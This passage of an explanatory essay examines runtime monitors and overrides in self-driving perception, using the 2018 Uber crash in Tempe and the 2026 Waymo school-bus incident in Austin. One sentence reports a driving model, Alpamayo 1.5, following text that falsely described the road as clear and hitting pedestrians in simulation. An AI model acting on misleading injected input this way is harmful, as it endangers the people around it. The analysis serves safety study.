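But by then other modules may have used the faulty output. If fusion has accepted the camera's result, the merged list has no pedestrian, the prediction module has not forecast where the person will walk, and the planner may have chosen a path through that spot. Marking the camera as faulty changes none of this. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes that faults early in a perception pipeline spread through the rest of it.

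To repair the damage, the system would have to rerun fusion without the camera, then prediction and planning. This takes time, and it works only if the other sensors can supply the missing information. LiDAR can detect a pedestrian but not the colour of a traffic light. Antonante and colleagues leave how to respond to a fault for future work.

### Memory that outlasts the correction

Running the modules again may still not be enough if one of them stores earlier estimates. A tracker follows each object over time and blends every new measurement with its previous estimate, so that a noisy detector does not make objects jump around. In its simplest form,

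new estimate = old estimate + g × (measurement − old estimate)

where g, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the tracker responds. Suppose the stored distance is 30 metres, the true distance stays at 20, and g is 0.3. If a monitor replaces every measurement with 20, the estimate falls to 27 metres, then 24.9, and is still 21.7 after five measurements. If the monitor corrects only one measurement and the detector goes back to reporting 30, the estimate climbs from 27 towards 30 again.

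The monitor could overwrite the stored estimate instead. That brings it to 20 metres immediately, but the next uncorrected measurement raises it to 23, so the monitor has to correct the detector's output as well. A drop from 30 to 20 metres in a tenth of a second also implies that the gap is closing at 100 m/s. A tracker might discard such a measurement as an error, or pass the false speed to the planner.

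Checks on consistency over time could work against a correction in a similar way. Antonante and colleagues suggest testing that an obstacle does not disappear while it should still be in view. This is a sensible way to catch missed detections, but when a monitor correctly deletes a phantom obstacle, the test could report the deletion as a fault.

Direct evidence on how long old estimates persist is hard to find. The correction in Miao and colleagues' system uses only the current perception output, and Jackson and colleagues' monitor checks each certificate without reference to earlier ones. The safety analysis in *Synergistic Simplex* leaves out dependencies between time steps. These choices keep the monitors simple, but none of the three studies measured whether a mistaken estimate persisted elsewhere in the system after a correction. The Othello experiments have a similar gap because they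 stopped after one predicted move.

Clearing the tracker's memory after every correction would remove the old estimate, but it would also remove the movement history the system needs to predict where someone is going. A car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had lost that history each time its software reclassified her.

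## Two road incidents, in Tempe in 2018 and Austin in 2026

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own driving software in the car, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such crashes, published its final report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report records how the software classified Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

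### How the software predicted a path

The software detected objects with LiDAR, radar and cameras, and classified each one as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

Whenever an object's class changed, the path predictor stopped using its earlier positions. Suppose the sensors locate an object and, one second later, find it 1.5 metres further right. The two positions show that it is moving right at 1.5 m/s. If the class changes at the second reading, the predictor has only one position to use and cannot calculate a speed.

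The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross the road, but only from their measured movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

### The last 5.6 seconds

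| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
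| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. She was walking from the car's left to its right, but most times the software reclassified her, it predicted that she would stay where she was. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

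The predictor was also wrong when it had some history to use. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the class had stayed the same long enough to provide some new history, but the predictor still placed her future path along the left lane, as it would for a vehicle or bicycle. The NTSB attributes the wrong predictions to the discarded history, the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the fact that the system assigned no goal to people crossing away from a crosswalk.

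Every new classification came from the software itself, not from an outside monitor, but the crash suggests how an override could have failed. Suppose a monitor had correctly changed "bicycle" to "pedestrian" 2.5 seconds before impact. If the path predictor had handled this like any other change of class, it would have discarded her history again. It would then have needed several new positions to predict that she was crossing, and it would have lost those too if the classifier had returned to "bicycle" in the meantime.

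### One second without braking

When the software recognised the emergency, it held back emergency braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

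The delay applied when avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. At 1.2 seconds, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Even if it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, stopping would have taken

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

After that second, braking within these limits still could not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

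The one-second delay probably mattered less than the wrong path predictions. Given the limit on how fast braking could build up, braking during that second would have reduced the speed by roughly ½ × 5 × 1² = 2.5 m/s, or about 6 mph. By contrast, the software had been detecting her for 4.4 seconds before it predicted a collision.

### The operator and Volvo's own brakes

The car had two safeguards that could have stopped it regardless of the software's output. One was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. It named her failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators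 as contributing factors.

The other safeguard was Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

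After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation does not show how much keeping the history helped, because the new version also classified her correctly from early on.

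### A wrong answer in Austin

In Austin, Texas, a person outside the car gave it false information. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so.

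Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it did the same, and nobody was hit.

The answer was an override but not a correction, because the bus's signals were active. The next action followed from the answer, since a driver does not have to wait for a bus whose signals are off.

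### What the order of events leaves open

The preliminary account does not describe how the software combined the worker's answer with its own perception. The software may have recognised the stop arms and given the answer more weight, or its detection of them may have been uncertain from the start. The car stopped and asked, which is consistent with either possibility. The account also does not include a reason for the worker's mistake.

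The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on how self-driving companies use remote workers, describes the car as relying on the incorrect information. That is the most natural reading, since the car stopped, sent a question, received an answer and then left, but this order of events does not prove that the answer caused the car to move. To confirm that it did, investigators would need the software's internal records, or a replay of the same scene with the answer "Yes" or no answer at all.

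The senator's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the worker outdated information, and whether the worker had a US driving licence. Neither a slow connection nor the lack of a licence seems a likely explanation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car passed. An unusually long delay is still possible. The workers without US licences are those Waymo employs abroad, and this one was in Michigan.

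### How a car can be in control and still follow bad advice

Waymo describes remote assistance as advice that its software "can decide to use or reject". About 70 workers are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. They respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. According to a company statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*, the requests are often multiple-choice questions. In more complex situations, a worker can propose a path for the car, according to Waymo (2024).

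Other companies describe similar arrangements. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the Austin incident a reason to doubt such assurances.

The incident does not establish whether Waymo's car could have rejected the answer. But a suggested path is easier to check than an answer to a factual question. If a worker proposes a path through a parked van, the car can compare the path with its own map of obstacles. When a car sends a worker a question about whether a bus's signals are active, its own evidence is presumably not clear enough to answer it. The car can still check that nobody is in the way, but passing the bus may be illegal even when the road is clear.

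A simple calculation shows how a car could weigh an answer and still follow a wrong one. It starts with the odds that the signals are active, according to its own perception, and updates them with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P("No" if active) / P("No" if inactive)

Suppose workers answer correctly 98% of the time, whether or not the signals are active. The last fraction is then 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02. If the car starts with a 60% probability that the signals are active, a "No" reduces it to 3%. If it starts at 99%, the same answer reduces it only to 67%, and the car should keep waiting. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's software may work quite differently, but they illustrate that advice has the most influence when the car's estimate is uncertain, which is also when the car is most likely to request it.

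Even at 3%, a cautious car might wait, because passing a bus that is loading children is much worse than losing a minute. The decision depends on the threshold for moving as well as on the probability. The calculation also assumes that the worker's mistakes are independent of the car's. If both rely on the same unclear camera images, the worker's answer adds less information than the formula implies.

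### The recall and the later incidents

Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles. Some cars had stopped for a bus and then set off again because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. An August 2025 update had changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, which led to these errors.

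In those cases, a car could respond correctly to the bus's signals at first and then move because its software separately determined that it was in another vehicle's way. If the software had already identified the signals correctly, correcting that part would not have helped. Waymo instead changed the software's priorities so that waiting for a bus with active signals took precedence over getting out of another vehicle's way.

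Waymo had installed this fix in all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on 12 January. That makes the old fault a less likely explanation for the car's departure, though it does not rule it out. The fix would also offer little protection against a wrong answer from a remote worker, because a rule about waiting for active signals has no effect if the software treats the signals as off.

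The violations continued after the fix. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that Waymo had received at least two dozen in Austin, including at least four since the update. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but the company had refused. Waymo said that none of the events involved a collision and that it was confident its cars behaved more safely around school buses than human drivers. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's, but one morning is too little evidence to compare its cars with human drivers.

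The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. On 9 November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB expected its investigation of the 12 January incident to take 12 to 14 months, so its conclusions are likely to come in early 2027.

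### When a system should obey an override

The two incidents call for different repairs. In Tempe, new classifications changed the predicted path, but the system lost the information about Herzberg's movement when the classification changed. Keeping that information would have given the predictor better evidence at each step. In Austin, the remote worker's answer was apparently enough to change what the car did, and making the software more responsive to remote workers would only have made a wrong "No" more dangerous. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the same weakness in simulation when it followed text that falsely described the road as clear and hit pedestrians.

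The software could accept "Yes" immediately but require stronger evidence before acting on "No", such as agreement from a second worker. A wrong "No" can send the car past children crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" keeps it waiting behind a bus it could have passed. If each worker independently missed active signals 2% of the time, both would miss them 0.04% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because both would be looking at the same images.

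A car that never accepted "No" would have little reason to ask, and could wait indefinitely behind a bus that was simply parked. The car could instead accept the answer provisionally, keep checking it against the cameras, and stop again if the signals became clear. That might have worked in Austin, where the stop arms were still extended as the car passed, but only if the software kept checking for them after receiving the answer.
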